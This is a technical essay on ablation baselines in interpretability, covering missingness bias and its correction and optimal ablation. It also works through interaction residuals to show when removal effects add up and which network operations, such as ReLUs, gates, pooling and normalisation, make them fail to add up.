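This comparison changes both the network and the method of removal, so some of the difference probably comes from the network. Even a crude constant does less damage to vision transformers. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian, 2023) cites work in which they kept up to 60% accuracy on ImageNet with 80% of the image randomly blacked out.

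Jain and colleagues also tested LIME, a method that switches off many random sets of image regions and scores each region by its influence on the prediction. They ran it with eight baseline colours and compared the top-ranked regions for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed barely more than random ones would, so changing the colour would largely change which regions LIME ranked highest for the same photograph and network.

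Retraining with half the patches blacked out at random made ResNet-50 much more stable but had little effect on the transformer, which was already stable when its tokens were dropped. But retraining produces a different network. Li and Janson add that training a network to cope with missing parts encourages it to spread the same computation over many parts, so retraining changes the importance of each part along with the bias.

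### Correcting the bias without retraining

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, test a much cheaper correction. They leave the network frozen and fit a linear layer on top of its logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities. If z is the vector of logits, the corrected scores are

R(z) = Wz + c,

where W is a matrix and c is a vector of offsets. With m classes there are m² + m numbers to fit, so a brain scan classifier with four classes needs only 20. The fit uses pairs of complete and ablated inputs, and its target is the class that the network itself predicted for the complete input. This is a convex problem, which means that any minimum that gradient descent reaches is the best possible correction of this form. In their timing experiments, fitting took no more than five seconds.

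They measure missingness bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often the network predicts each class on ablated inputs and how often it does so on complete ones. If a network predicts "tumour" for half of the complete scans and a tenth of the ablated ones, and "no tumour" for the rest, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It is zero if the frequencies are unchanged.

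The experiments covered eight medical datasets: three of images, two of medical questions and three of tables. For images, they used a vision transformer and replaced the removed features with black patches. For questions, they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model, and the made-up word "UNKWORDS". For tables, they used column means and XGBoost, which builds decision trees and is not a neural network. Because the bias grows with the fraction of features removed, the experiments used a separately fitted correction for each fraction, 16 for images and 10 each for text and tables.

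These sets of corrections often matched or beat full retraining, which is surprising because retraining can change far more than 20 numbers. Retraining gave a bias of 0.00067 on brain scans but 0.170 and 0.152 on the two sets of medical questions. Designing a model to handle missing data didn't guarantee low bias either. XGBoost can accept empty cells directly, yet this seemed to make the bias worse on two of the three tables.

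Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often a superficial fault in the outputs. Their further tests weaken the case for their method over retraining. A single correction for all fractions usually did worse than retraining, so the method's advantage seems to come from using a set of specialised corrections. With longer training, retraining sometimes did better. The method also needs access to logits, which providers of commercial models may not offer, and it can overfit when there are many classes.

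The measure uses only total frequencies, so a network that swapped every "tumour" for "healthy" and vice versa would score zero if the classes were equally common. It can also penalise sensible behaviour. Suppose 80% of complete scans get the prediction "healthy" and the ablation hides everything useful. The best guess is then always "healthy", but that scores ln(1/0.8), about 0.22.

If a single-feature effect is measured by applying the same correction to the complete and the ablated input, the offset c cancels in the subtraction, leaving W(z − z′). A constant shift towards "healthy" caused by the black patches therefore remains in the effect on the logit scale. Separate corrections for complete and ablated inputs can remove this shift, but the correction then depends on how many features are at baseline, so single-feature and joint effects come from different functions.

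The evidence that explanations improve after the correction is partly circular. On brain scans, LIME and SHAP scored better on a test of whether the top-ranked patches alone preserved the network's confidence. That test uses ablated inputs, and the correction had already been fitted to reproduce the original prediction on ablated inputs, so some improvement was likely even if the rankings had stayed the same.

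### Baselines in tests of attribution methods

Researchers also use ablation to decide which explanation method is best. The deletion test replaces pixels in the order a method ranks them, most important first, and records how quickly the score of the predicted class falls. A faster fall counts as a sign of a better explanation. The insertion test starts from an image made only of baseline pixels and restores the original pixels in the same order.

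Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The ranking of the methods changed with the baseline for both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, so anyone who wanted a particular method to rank first could look for a baseline that favoured it.

They show that the problem exists even for linear models. Replacing a feature with zero changes the output by its weight times its value. The best ranking for a deletion test with a zero baseline therefore uses that product, and Integrated Gradients and occlusion both provide it. If the researcher instead perturbs each feature by adding uniform noise, the size of the change depends on the weight alone, and the winners are Saliency and SmoothGrad, two methods based on the gradient without the input's value. In the example at the start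 of this section, zero puts feature 2 ahead by 7 to 6, while added noise puts feature 1 ahead because its weight is three times as large. (Added noise isn't a constant baseline, since the altered value still depends on the original one.)

The insertion test gave a much more stable order, but Picard and colleagues don't trust it. They used the network's internal activity to measure how far each altered image was from its nearest training example. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were clearly off-distribution, whereas most of the deletion score came from images with few replaced pixels. The stable order of the insertion test may therefore reflect how well methods help the network recover from a strange image, rather than how well they find the pixels that matter in a normal one.

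The goal was a baseline that removes information and keeps the image close to the training data, but none of the existing baselines tested did both. Those that removed information more effectively also pushed the image further from the training data. Most baselines weren't even neutral when they filled the whole image, since the network still confidently predicted some class.

Filling the gap with realistic content from a generative model doesn't avoid this trade-off. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the test removes the snow, the generative model fills the gap with more snow, based on the rest of the picture, so the output hardly changes even though snow was the deciding feature. If the test removes the dog, the generative model may fill that gap with snow too, which adds evidence for "husky".

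Picard and colleagues propose a separate baseline for each network. They search for an image that sets all activity entering the final layer to zero, so that only that layer's constant terms contribute to the class scores. This baseline gave a better trade-off than the existing ones. However, the search may not find the best such image, and even if the whole image is neutral, a patch of it may not be neutral inside a photograph. Using a different baseline for each network also makes networks harder to compare.

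Geiger and colleagues decided against relying on ablation tests for their medical images. They had tried three replacement values: the mean of the image, the midpoint between its darkest and brightest values, and the average healthy scan. The results depended on which one they used. They then took the attributions computed with a zero baseline and set those outside the marked diseased region to zero. If the tests measured medical relevance, this map should have been among the best, because all of its attribution was inside the region, but it was not consistently so, especially when they removed individual top-ranked pixels.

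The study offers two explanations. The classifier may use information outside the diseased region, or the output may fall because the replaced pixels make the image off-distribution. The experiment can't distinguish between them. If the first explanation is right, the ablation test correctly showed that the classifier and the experts use different information. The study is therefore a reason not to use ablation tests to measure medical relevance, but it doesn't show that they fail to measure what a classifier uses.

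### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson approach the problem from the other direction. Instead of asking which constant means "absent", they choose the one that harms the network's performance least. For a feature or internal component A, the optimal constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(f(X with A set to a), f(X))],

where L is a loss that measures how far the altered output is from the original one, and the expectation runs over a chosen set of inputs. They call the method *optimal ablation*.

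Every constant removes the original information completely. If one constant gives a higher loss than another, the extra loss must come from spoofing, because the same information is missing in both cases. The constant with the lowest loss therefore gives the best estimate of the damage due to deletion alone. Random replacements drawn independently of the input can't improve on this estimate, because their expected loss is an average of the losses of individual constants, which can't be lower than the minimum.

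In the earlier example, f(x) = ReLU(x − 2), suppose x is equally likely to be 0 or 4, so the normal outputs are 0 and 2, and the loss is the squared error. A zero baseline always gives an output of 0, so the squared errors are 0 and 4 and the average loss is 2. The mean baseline, 2, also gives an output of 0 and therefore the same loss. Drawing the replacement at random from 0 and 4 gives an average loss of 2 as well. The optimal constant is 3, which gives an output of 1, halfway between the two normal outputs, and a loss of 1. In a linear network with squared error, the optimal constant is the mean.

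Li and Janson measured the difference for attention heads and other internal components of GPT-2-small, a language model from 2019, on the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. If their argument is right, most of the damage from the standard constants in this task was spoofing.

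The method also applies to inputs. In prompts about facts, such as the city in which the Eiffel Tower stands, the researchers replaced the vectors of the words that name the subject. GPT-2-XL, a larger version of the same model, gave the correct answer an average probability of 30.6% on the original prompts. Adding random noise to the subject's vectors reduced this to 12.3%, and replacing them with a learned constant reduced it to 8.7%. The argument above covers replacements that are independent of the input, but noisy vectors still contain some information about the subject, so the lower figure for the constant doesn't contradict it.

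Even the best constant causes some spoofing if every available value carries at least weak information. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which may stop short of the optimum. The result also need not be realistic. The optimal blood pressure could be negative, and the optimal vector for a word may not correspond to any word.

The result also depends on which inputs the expectation is taken over. If a feature has the same value in all of them, that value is an optimal constant, and the feature's measured importance is zero, however much the output depends on it. A black pixel has zero importance under a black baseline for the same reason, since replacing it with the constant leaves the input unchanged.

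The best constant for one feature depends on which other features are also fixed, and this is the main difficulty in adding up several effects. For example, the network min(1, x1 + x2) outputs 1 when either input is 1. If the four combinations of 0 and 1 are equally likely and only one input is replaced, the constant that minimises squared error is 0.5. If both inputs are replaced with 0.5, the output is always 1 and the loss is 0.25. Two constants that add up to 0.75 reduce the loss to 0.1875. A researcher who optimises the constants separately for each set of features therefore measures the single-feature and joint effects against different baselines, and needs to use the same baseline for all of them before testing whether the effects add up.

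## When do the effects of several replacements sum exactly?

For a fixed input x and baseline b, each of the d features is either on (at its value in x) or off (at its value in b). Every ablation therefore runs the network on one of 2^d inputs, and whether the effects add up depends only on the network's outputs at those inputs. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) describes deep networks in this way, where "off" can mean a zero vector, a word outside the vocabulary or a feature's average value.

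### Residuals for pairs and larger sets

The interaction residual of features i and j, I_ij = Δ_ij − Δ_i − Δ_j, is how much removing one feature changes the effect of removing the other.

With three features, there may be a part of the joint effect that neither the single effects nor the pair residuals account for. That part is the residual of the triple. In general, the residual of a set T is what remains of its joint effect after subtracting the single effects and the residuals of all smaller subsets with at least two features:

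I_T = Δ_T − (sum of Δ_i over i in T) − (sum of I_R over smaller subsets R of T with |R| ≥ 2).

Here |R| is the number of features in R. Substituting the formulas for the smaller residuals leaves an expression in joint effects only, with alternating signs:

I_T = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) Δ_R, summed over all non-empty subsets R of T.

This is the principle of inclusion and exclusion. For three features it gives

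I_123 = Δ_123 − Δ_12 − Δ_13 − Δ_23 + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + Δ_3.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves the same decomposition, with the same signs, for the internal components of language models. Other papers use different signs. Dhamdhere and colleagues measure the effect of adding features, which reverses the sign for pairs. Network A, the AND of two inputs, then gets +1, and network B, the OR, gets −1.

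Two networks with three inputs show what the triple residual adds. Both have the input (1, 1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0, 0). The first extends network B to three inputs and outputs 1 if any input is on. The second, used in an earlier example, outputs 1 if at least two inputs are on.

| | Any input on | At least two on |
|---|---|---|
| Each single effect | 0 | 0 |
| Each joint effect of a pair | 0 | 1 |
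| Joint effect of all three | 1 | 1 |
| Each pair residual | 0 | 1 |
| Triple residual | 1 | −2 |

In the "any input on" network, the effects of replacing single features can sum exactly for every pair but not for all three, so testing each feature and each pair isn't enough to show that all three effects add up.

### Why every residual has to be zero

The effects sum for every set of features exactly when every residual of two or more features is zero. To prove this, rearrange the definition of the residual:

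Δ_S = (sum of Δ_i over i in S) + (sum of I_T over subsets T of S with |T| ≥ 2).

If all these residuals are zero, only the single effects remain, so the effects sum. Conversely, suppose some residual is not zero, and let T be a smallest set with a nonzero residual. The residual of every proper subset of T is then zero, so Δ_T equals the sum of the single effects plus I_T. Since I_T is not zero, the effects do not sum for T.

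There are 2^d − d − 1 such residuals for d features, or 65,519 for 16 features. If a study makes claims only about single features and pairs, the 120 pair residuals are enough.

A common shortcut is to replace all the features at once and compare the change in output with the sum of the single effects. This is much weaker evidence, because it tests only whether the residuals add up to zero. Suppose a network has four inputs, applies network A to the first two and network B to the last two, and adds the results. At (1, 1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the single effects are 1, 1, 0 and 0. They sum to 2, which matches the drop from 2 to 0 when all four inputs are replaced. But replacing only the first two lowers the output by 1, although their single effects sum to 2, and replacing only the last two also lowers it by 1, although their single effects sum to 0. These residuals of −1 and +1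 cancel when all four inputs are replaced.

Whether the effects sum exactly doesn't depend on whether they are measured from x or from the baseline. The decomposition above is an anchored decomposition, which describes a function by its changes from a chosen point, the anchor. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) traces the idea back at least to Sobol' in 1969. The one-feature terms are remove-one effects with the sign reversed when the anchor is x, and restore-one effects when it is the baseline. A related decomposition, the functional ANOVA, averages over the other variables instead of fixing them.

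*On decompositions of multivariate functions* (Kuo, Sloan and colleagues, 2010) gives one general formula for all of these decompositions and proves that they are minimal. If a function can be written as a sum without a term that depends jointly on some set of variables, none of these decompositions has a term for that set or for any larger set containing it. So the remove-one and restore-one designs can give residuals of different sizes, but if all residuals are zero in one design, they are all zero in the other.

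### Conditions that guarantee additivity

The effects sum if the network is a sum of one-feature functions,

f(x) = c + g_1(x_1) + … + g_d(x_d).

Replacing the features in S changes only their own terms, so Δ_S is the sum over S of the single effects Δ_i = g_i(x_i) − g_i(b_i). The functions g_i can be arbitrarily nonlinear. For example, let f = x1² + 2^x2, with x = (3, 4) and b = (1, 2). The single effects are 9 − 1 = 8 and 16 − 4 = 12, and the joint effect is 25 − 5 = 20.

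Additive effects don't show that a network is linear. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) points out that if two features have only two possible values each, any sum of one-feature functions is equivalent to a plane. An ablation study uses only two values of each feature, so it can't distinguish a curve from a straight line.

A special case is an affine function, which is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. The effect of replacing x_i with b_i is then w_i(x_i − b_i), and the separate effects sum to the joint effect for every input and every baseline.

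Even in an affine network, the effects may not sum exactly if the features overlap. For example, if a researcher moves a grey square across a photograph in steps smaller than its width, neighbouring squares share pixels. Adding the separate effects of two neighbouring squares counts the shared pixels twice, but replacing both squares together changes them only once.

Most deep networks are not affine, but a network made of linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise affine. Each ReLU is either active, passing its input on, or inactive, outputting zero. Inputs that share the same pattern of active and inactive ReLUs form a linear region, within which the network computes a single affine function. If all the tested settings lie in one linear region, the effects therefore sum exactly.

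A researcher can check whether any ReLU switches on or off without running the network on all 2^d combinations of original and replaced features. The value entering a ReLU in the first layer is c + Σ w_i x_i. If b_i is the constant that replaces x_i, the smallest value over all combinations is c + Σ min(w_i x_i, w_i b_i), and the largest is the same expression with max. If this range doesn't cross zero for any ReLU in the layer, the values entering the second layer are also affine over all combinations, and the researcher can repeat the calculation there. In a large image network, though, we expect replacing a whole patch to switch at least some ReLUs.

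The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) is additive even if both ReLUs switch, because each term depends on only one feature.

The effects also sum if the features act through separate branches that meet only in a sum. Suppose f = F(u) + G(v), where one feature is in u and the other is in v. Replacing both features changes F by as much as replacing the first alone would, and G by as much as replacing the second alone would. Each branch can be a deep network, but only affine steps can follow the sum. Network A applies a ReLU after adding its two inputs, which breaks additivity.

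Features that share a branch can still interact, so additivity may depend on how the researcher groups them. Tsang and colleagues use the function x1x2 + x3 as an example. At (2, 3, 4), replacing x1, x2 and x3 separately with zero lowers the output by 6, 6 and 4, which sum to 16, but replacing all three together lowers it by 10. If the researcher treats x1 and x2 as one feature, its effect is 6, which adds to x3's effect of 4 to give the joint effect of 10.

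Their method, Archipelago, searches for such groups. It tests each pair of features twice, once with the other features at their actual values and once with the others at baseline, and merges interacting pairs that share a feature. The second test would detect the interactions in the three-input OR above, where the pair residuals are zero only while the third input is on.

Two tests per pair aren't always enough. Suppose five inputs are on, and the network outputs 1 if at least three are on and 0 otherwise. Whichever inputs in a pair are replaced, the output stays at 1 if the other three are on and at 0 if they are off. Every pair therefore passes both tests, but replacing all five inputs lowers the output by 1. Tsang and colleagues assume there are no interactions that appear only in larger mixtures of actual and baseline values, because they consider them unlikely.

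### The same network with different baselines

At the input (1, 1), the effects in network A, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), add up for some baselines. With a baseline of (0.8, 0.8), replacing either input lowers the output from 1 to 0.8, and replacing both lowers it to 0.6. Each single effect is 0.2, and the joint effect is their sum, 0.4.

| Baseline | Single effects | Joint effect | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
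| (0.8, 0.8) | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.6, 0.6 | 1 | −0.2 |
| (0, 0) | 1, 1 | 1 | −1 |

When the baseline is at least 0.5, the sum x1 + x2 is at least 1 in all four settings, so the network computes x1 + x2 − 1 in each of them. With a lower baseline, replacing both inputs takes the sum below 1, where the output stays at zero instead of becoming negative.

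Whether the effects sum depends on the input as well as the network and the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), network B, min(1, x1 + x2), is not additive at (1, 1) but is additive at (0.4, 0.4). The single effects there are 0.4 each and the joint effect is 0.8, because x1 + x2 never reaches the maximum of 1. Similarly, effects that sum for a grey baseline on one set of photographs may not sum for a black baseline or on other photographs.

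### How curvature limits the residual

If f is smooth, meaning here that its second derivatives exist and are continuous, they limit the size of a pair's residual. Keep all other features at their actual values and write f(x_i, x_j) for the output. The effect of replacing i while j is on is the integral of the slope in x_i:

f(x_i, x_j) − f(b_i, x_j) = ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (s, x_j) ds, for s from b_i to x_i.

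The effect of replacing i while j is off is the same integral with b_j in place of x_j. Subtracting the first effect from the second gives the residual. At each s, the difference between the two slopes is itself an integral of the mixed second derivative, so

I_ij = −∫∫ ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j (s, t) dt ds,

where s runs from b_i to x_i and t from b_j to x_j. An integral can't exceed the size of the area times the largest value on it. Therefore

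|I_ij| ≤ |x_i − b_i| · |x_j − b_j| · max |∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j|,

with the maximum taken over the rectangle between the baseline and actual values.

Only the mixed derivative appears in the integral, so the curvature in one feature alone, ∂²f/∂x_i², does not affect the residual. This is consistent with the result that a sum of one-feature functions is additive however curved they are. The residual is zero if the mixed derivative is zero on the whole rectangle, but it can also be zero because positive and negative parts of the integral cancel.

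For the product f = x1x2, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere and the bound is exact. At (10, 10) with a baseline of (8, 8), the single effects are 20 each, the joint effect is 36 and the residual is −4. Moving the baseline to (9, 9) halves both distances. The single effects fall to 10 each, the joint effect to 19 and the residual to −1, so the size of the residual drops from a tenth of the sum of the single effects to a twentieth. In a smooth network, the effects of small replacements nearly add up, but replacing a word or a patch with a constant is rarely a small change.

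Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive the bound for internal components, which are vectors, and show that common operations in language models, such as softmax and GELU (a smooth alternative to the ReLU), have all the derivatives it needs. Their derivation also covers an input feature made of many numbers, such as a patch. The distances become the lengths of the two change vectors, and a norm of the matrix of second derivatives replaces the single derivative. The largest second derivative of a big network is hard to find and may be very large, so the bound is more useful for seeing how the residual grows with distance than for calculating a limit in practice.

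### Why the bound fails for ReLU networks

The bound does not hold for ReLU networks in general. Their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the bound would imply that every residual is zero, but network A has a residual of −1.

The mistake is in the second integration. In network A, the slope in x1 is 0 when x1 + x2 is below 1 and 1 when it is above. Replacing input 2 moves the input across the line x1 + x2 = 1, so the slope jumps from 1 to 0. The derivative of the slope is zero on both sides of the jump and doesn't exist at the jump, so integrating it misses the change. The first integration is still valid. With input 2 on, the slope is 1 as x1 goes from 0 to 1, and with input 2 off it is 0. The effect of input 1 therefore falls from 1 to 0, and this change of −1 is the residual.

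Griebel, Kuo and Sloan discuss a similar function, max(x1 − x2 + ½, 0), in *The Smoothing Effect of the ANOVA Decomposition*, in connection with pricing financial options. Its mixed derivative exists only as a "delta function" concentrated entirely on the kink, so the derivative has no finite maximum to put into the bound.

A weaker bound does survive. The residual is the difference between two effects of the same replacement, one with the other feature on and one with it off. If the output never changes by more than L per unit of either input, neither effect can exceed L times the distance replaced, so

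|I_ij| ≤ 2L · min(|x_i − b_i|, |x_j − b_j|).

For network A, L is 1, so the bound is 2, while the residual's actual size is 1. This bound shrinks in proportion to the distance, not to its square, and a residual at a kink can shrink at the same rate. For example, the input (0.5, 0.5) is on network A's kink. With a baseline of (0.5 + t, 0.5 − t) for small positive t, the single effects are −t and 0, the joint effect is 0, and the residual is t. Making t smaller doesn't bring the effects closer to additive in relative terms. Away from a kink, a small enough replacement stays in one linear region, so the residual is exactly zero.

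None of this affects the measurement of a residual, which requires only the outputs at four settings. Tsang and colleagues describe this four-point difference as a discrete version of the mixed derivative. They note that Integrated Hessians, which uses actual second derivatives, doesn't apply to ReLU functions.

### The additive share of variance

A network whose effects don't sum exactly may still be close to additive. One way to measure this is to choose settings at random, with each feature on or off with probability ½, independently of the others. Let V be the variance of the output over these settings. Then find the additive model

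a = c + θ_1 s_1 + … + θ_d s_d

that has the smallest mean squared error, where s_i is 1 if feature i is on and 0 if it is off. The additive share of variance is

1 − (mean squared error of a) / V.

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026), Ma and colleagues define the complement of this number, the fraction that the additive model leaves unexplained. They use it for learned features inside language models, but the definition works equally well for inputs. They prove that the unexplained fraction is zero exactly when the function is additive on all the settings. (If the output never varies, V is zero and they set the unexplained fraction to zero.)

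Because the features are independent, the best θ_i is the average output with feature i on minus the average with it off. These averages are ½ and 0 in network A and 1 and ½ in network B, so both coefficients are ½ in both networks. The constant c makes the average prediction equal to the average output.

| Setting | A: output | A: additive model | B: output | B: additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
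| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Every prediction is wrong by 0.25, so the mean squared error is 1/16 in both networks. An output that is 1 in a quarter or three quarters of cases has variance ¼ × ¾ = 3/16. The additive share is therefore 1 − (1/16)/(3/16) = 2/3 for both.

The joint effect is 1 in both networks. The single effects at x are each 1 in network A, so their sum overstates the joint effect, and each 0 in network B, so their sum misses it. The additive share doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the mean squared error for two features is I_12²/16 and squaring removes the sign of I_12. The additive model's coefficients are ½ in both networks, because each is the average of the remove-one and the restore-one effect. They add up to the correct joint effect, although the model is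 wrong at every setting.

The gap between the additive share and the effects at x can be even wider. The network that outputs 1 if at least two of three inputs are on has an additive share of 3/4, but all its remove-one and restore-one effects are zero. Each input's coefficient is ½, which comes entirely from settings where exactly one of the other two inputs is on.

AND and OR become less additive as the number of features grows. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) gives a way to calculate how much, by splitting a function into one part for each set of features and assigning each part a weight. The additive share is the total weight of the single-feature sets divided by the total weight of all non-empty sets. For an AND or an OR of d features, all 2^d − 1 non-empty sets have the same weight, so the share is d/(2^d − 1), which is 2/3 for two features, 3/7 for three and about 1% for ten.

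A high additive share doesn't guarantee that the effects sum for every set, because one large effect can dominate the variance. For example, let f = 10x1 + ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1), which adds a feature with a much larger effect to network A. With inputs of 1 and baselines of 0, the variance is 25 + 3/16 and the mean squared error is still 1/16, so the additive share is about 99.75%. But the single effects of x2 and x3 still sum to twice their joint effect.

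The share also depends on how often features are off. If each feature stays on with probability p, the additive share is 2p/(1 + p) for network A and 2(1 − p)/(2 − p) for network B. Both are 67% at p = ½, but at p = 0.9 they are 95% and 18%. When p is high, most sampled settings replace one feature or none. Network A's output falls by the same amount for either single replacement, so an additive model fits it well. Network B's output falls only when both inputs are off, which happens in 1% of settings at p = 0.9, and an additive model captures little of that drop. An additive share is hard to interpret without knowing the probability used to draw the settings.

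The share does limit how badly an additive model can rank combinations of features. Ma and colleagues draw two random settings and check whether the best additive model ranks their outputs correctly, weighting each mistake by the squared difference between the true outputs. They prove that the weighted mistakes, divided by the total of all squared differences, can't exceed the unexplained share. With a 95% share, the limit is 5%. Networks A and B have a limit of 1/3, but the additive model in the table ranks every pair of unequal outputs correctly, so the limit can be far above the actual error.

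With many features, running all 2^d settings is impractical. Ma and colleagues fit the additive model by least squares on a random sample of settings and measure its error on others. On artificial functions built to leave 10%, 30% and 50% of the variance unexplained, this method recovered the correct fractions. But the fitted coefficients generally differ a little from the best ones, which increases the expected error on new settings. Estimates from small samples therefore tend to make a network look less additive than it is.

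## Which operations in a deep network make the sum fail?

Affine layers can't break the sum by themselves, so the failures start at the operations between them that aren't affine.

### Thresholds and saturation

Suppose a network adds the contributions of two features to a total u and then applies a function g. If replacing feature 1 lowers the total by a1 and replacing feature 2 lowers it by a2, the interaction residual is

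I_12 = g(u − a1) + g(u − a2) − g(u) − g(u − a1 − a2).

The sign of the residual depends on how g bends. A ReLU is flat below its threshold and rises above it. If both features raise the total, replacing one moves the total towards the flat part, so replacing the other then has less effect than it would alone. The residual is therefore negative or zero, and for network A, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), it is −1. Network B, min(1, x1 + x2), rises at low totals and is flat at high ones. Replacing one feature moves the total towards the rising part, so replacing the other then has more effect, and the residual is +1.

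These signs flip if the two features push the total in opposite directions. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) studies the negative weights that let a unit that responds to bananas stay inactive for a duck's bill. A simple version is ReLU(x1 − x2), where x1 is 1 if a photograph contains a curved yellow shape and x2 is 1 if it contains a duck's eye. With both present, the output is 0. Covering the shape leaves it at 0, covering the eye raises it to 1, and covering both leaves it at 0. The single effects are 0 and −1, the joint effect is 0, and the residual is +1.

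The eye changes the output here only because the yellow shape is present. In a photograph without the shape, the output is 0 with or without the eye, even though the negative weight is the same.

### Probability or log-odds

A classifier's last step converts scores into probabilities, and this step alone can stop the separate effects from adding up. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 0.5 and has no upper or lower limit.

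Suppose a network's log-odds are 1 + 2x1 + 2x2, both features are 1 and both baselines are 0. Replacing either feature with its baseline lowers the log-odds from 5 to 3, and replacing both lowers them to 1. The two separate effects of 2 add up to the joint effect of 4. The effects on the probability don't add up, as the first row of the table shows. The other two rows change only the constant term in the log-odds.

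| Log-odds | Probability, nothing replaced | One replaced | Both replaced | Each single effect | Joint effect | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2x1 + 2x2 | 0.993 | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.041 | 0.262 | +0.181 |
| −2 + 2x1 + 2x2 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.381 | 0.762 | 0 |
| −5 + 2x1 + 2x2 | 0.269 | 0.047 | 0.007 | 0.222 | 0.262 | −0.181 |

The probability saturates near 1, so each feature seems unimportant while the other is present. Near 0, it behaves like a threshold, and the single effects sum to more than the joint effect. The two kinds of curvature cancel exactly in the middle row. A researcher who reports probabilities could find redundancy in confident predictions and synergy in unlikely ones, even if the network adds evidence the same way in both.

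For networks with many classes, Tsang et al. and Sarpong and Commey both take f to be the logit of one class. This avoids the curvature but introduces an ambiguity, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If a replacement lowers every logit by 3, the measured effect is 3 even though the prediction hasn't changed. The difference between two classes' logits avoids this problem because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

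Changing the scale can't remove every interaction. Network A outputs 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. On any scale that keeps the two outputs distinct, replacing input 1 has an effect only when input 2 is on. Network B also has an interaction on any such scale, but there replacing input 1 has an effect only when input 2 is off. Taking logs does remove the interaction in a product of positive numbers, since log(x1x2) = log x1 + log x2.

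### Products and gates

For the product f = x1x2, the residual is exactly

I_12 = −(x1 − b_1)(x2 − b_2).

It is negative if both features are above their baselines or both below, and positive if one is above and the other below. At (3, 5) with baselines of 2, it is −(1)(3) = −3, as in the earlier example. At (3, 1) with the same baselines, it is +1.

Networks use products as gates, which multiply content by a number between 0 and 1 to control how much of it passes on. Gates are central to LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network, and many language models have them in their feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Suppose the content is 10 and the gate is 0.9, so the output is 9. The baselines are 0 for the content and 0.1 for the gate. Replacing only the gate with its baseline lowers the output to 1, an effect of 8. Replacing only the content lowers it to 0, an effect of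 9. Replacing both also gives 0, so the joint effect is 9 and the residual is −8.

In a trained network, one word may influence both the gate and the content. Its single-feature effect then includes an interaction between two routes through the network, and comparing the word with other features will not reveal that interaction.

### Max pooling

Max pooling, which is common in image networks, outputs the largest of several values. For max(5, 4) with a baseline of 0, replacing the 5 lowers the output to 4, an effect of 1. Replacing the 4 leaves the output at 5, an effect of 0. Replacing both lowers the output to 0, a joint effect of 5. The separate effects add up to 1, so the residual is +4.

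Under max pooling, if two values are both above a shared baseline, the residual is the smaller value minus the baseline, because the smaller value adds that much to the output once the larger one is replaced. If the larger value is 5 and the smaller is no more than 4.5, a baseline of 4.5 gives single effects of 0.5 and 0, a joint effect of 0.5 and a residual of 0. Pooling over more positions makes the problem harder to detect. If four positions all have the value 5, the output falls only when all four are replaced with 0. Average pooling over a fixed number of positions is affine, so it doesn't cause this failure.

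### Normalisation

A normalisation layer divides a vector by a measure of its size, so each component affects how all the others are scaled. For example, the vector (3, 4, 12) has length √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13, so if the output is the first component after division, it equals 3/13.

| Components set to 0 | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | |
| First | 0 | 0.231 |
| Second | 0.243 | −0.012 |
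| Third | 0.600 | −0.369 |
| First and second | 0 | 0.231 |
| Second and third | 1 | −0.769 |

The output reads only the first component, but removing the second still changes the output because it shortens the vector. Once the first component is 0, the output is 0 whatever the length, so removing the second has no effect. The residual for the first and second is therefore +0.012. For the second and third it is −0.388, because removing either one shortens the vector and increases the effect of removing the other.

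The two normalisation layers used in most language models differ only slightly from this example. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the components, which is the vector's length times a constant. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the components and then divides by their standard deviation. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, uses means and variances fixed after training, so in normal use it is affine and can't make the sum fail.

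Researchers sometimes treat LayerNorm as affine too, by keeping the divisor from the original run. In the example, dividing by 13 throughout gives effects of 3/13, 0 and 0, which add up but omit the rescaling. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect of this omission in GPT-2 Small (*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, 2025). They subtracted each attention head's output just before the final normalisation and recorded the change in the correct token's logit, once with a recomputed divisor and once with the old one. On average, the two results differed by 49% of the size of the recomputed effect.

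They then removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 models by replacing each divisor with a constant, one layer at a time, and training briefly after each step. In the resulting version of GPT-2 Small the discrepancy was 0%, while ordinary further training left it at 58%. The comparison shows that the divisor changes too much to ignore, although it concerns internal components, and a wrong divisor is not an interaction residual.

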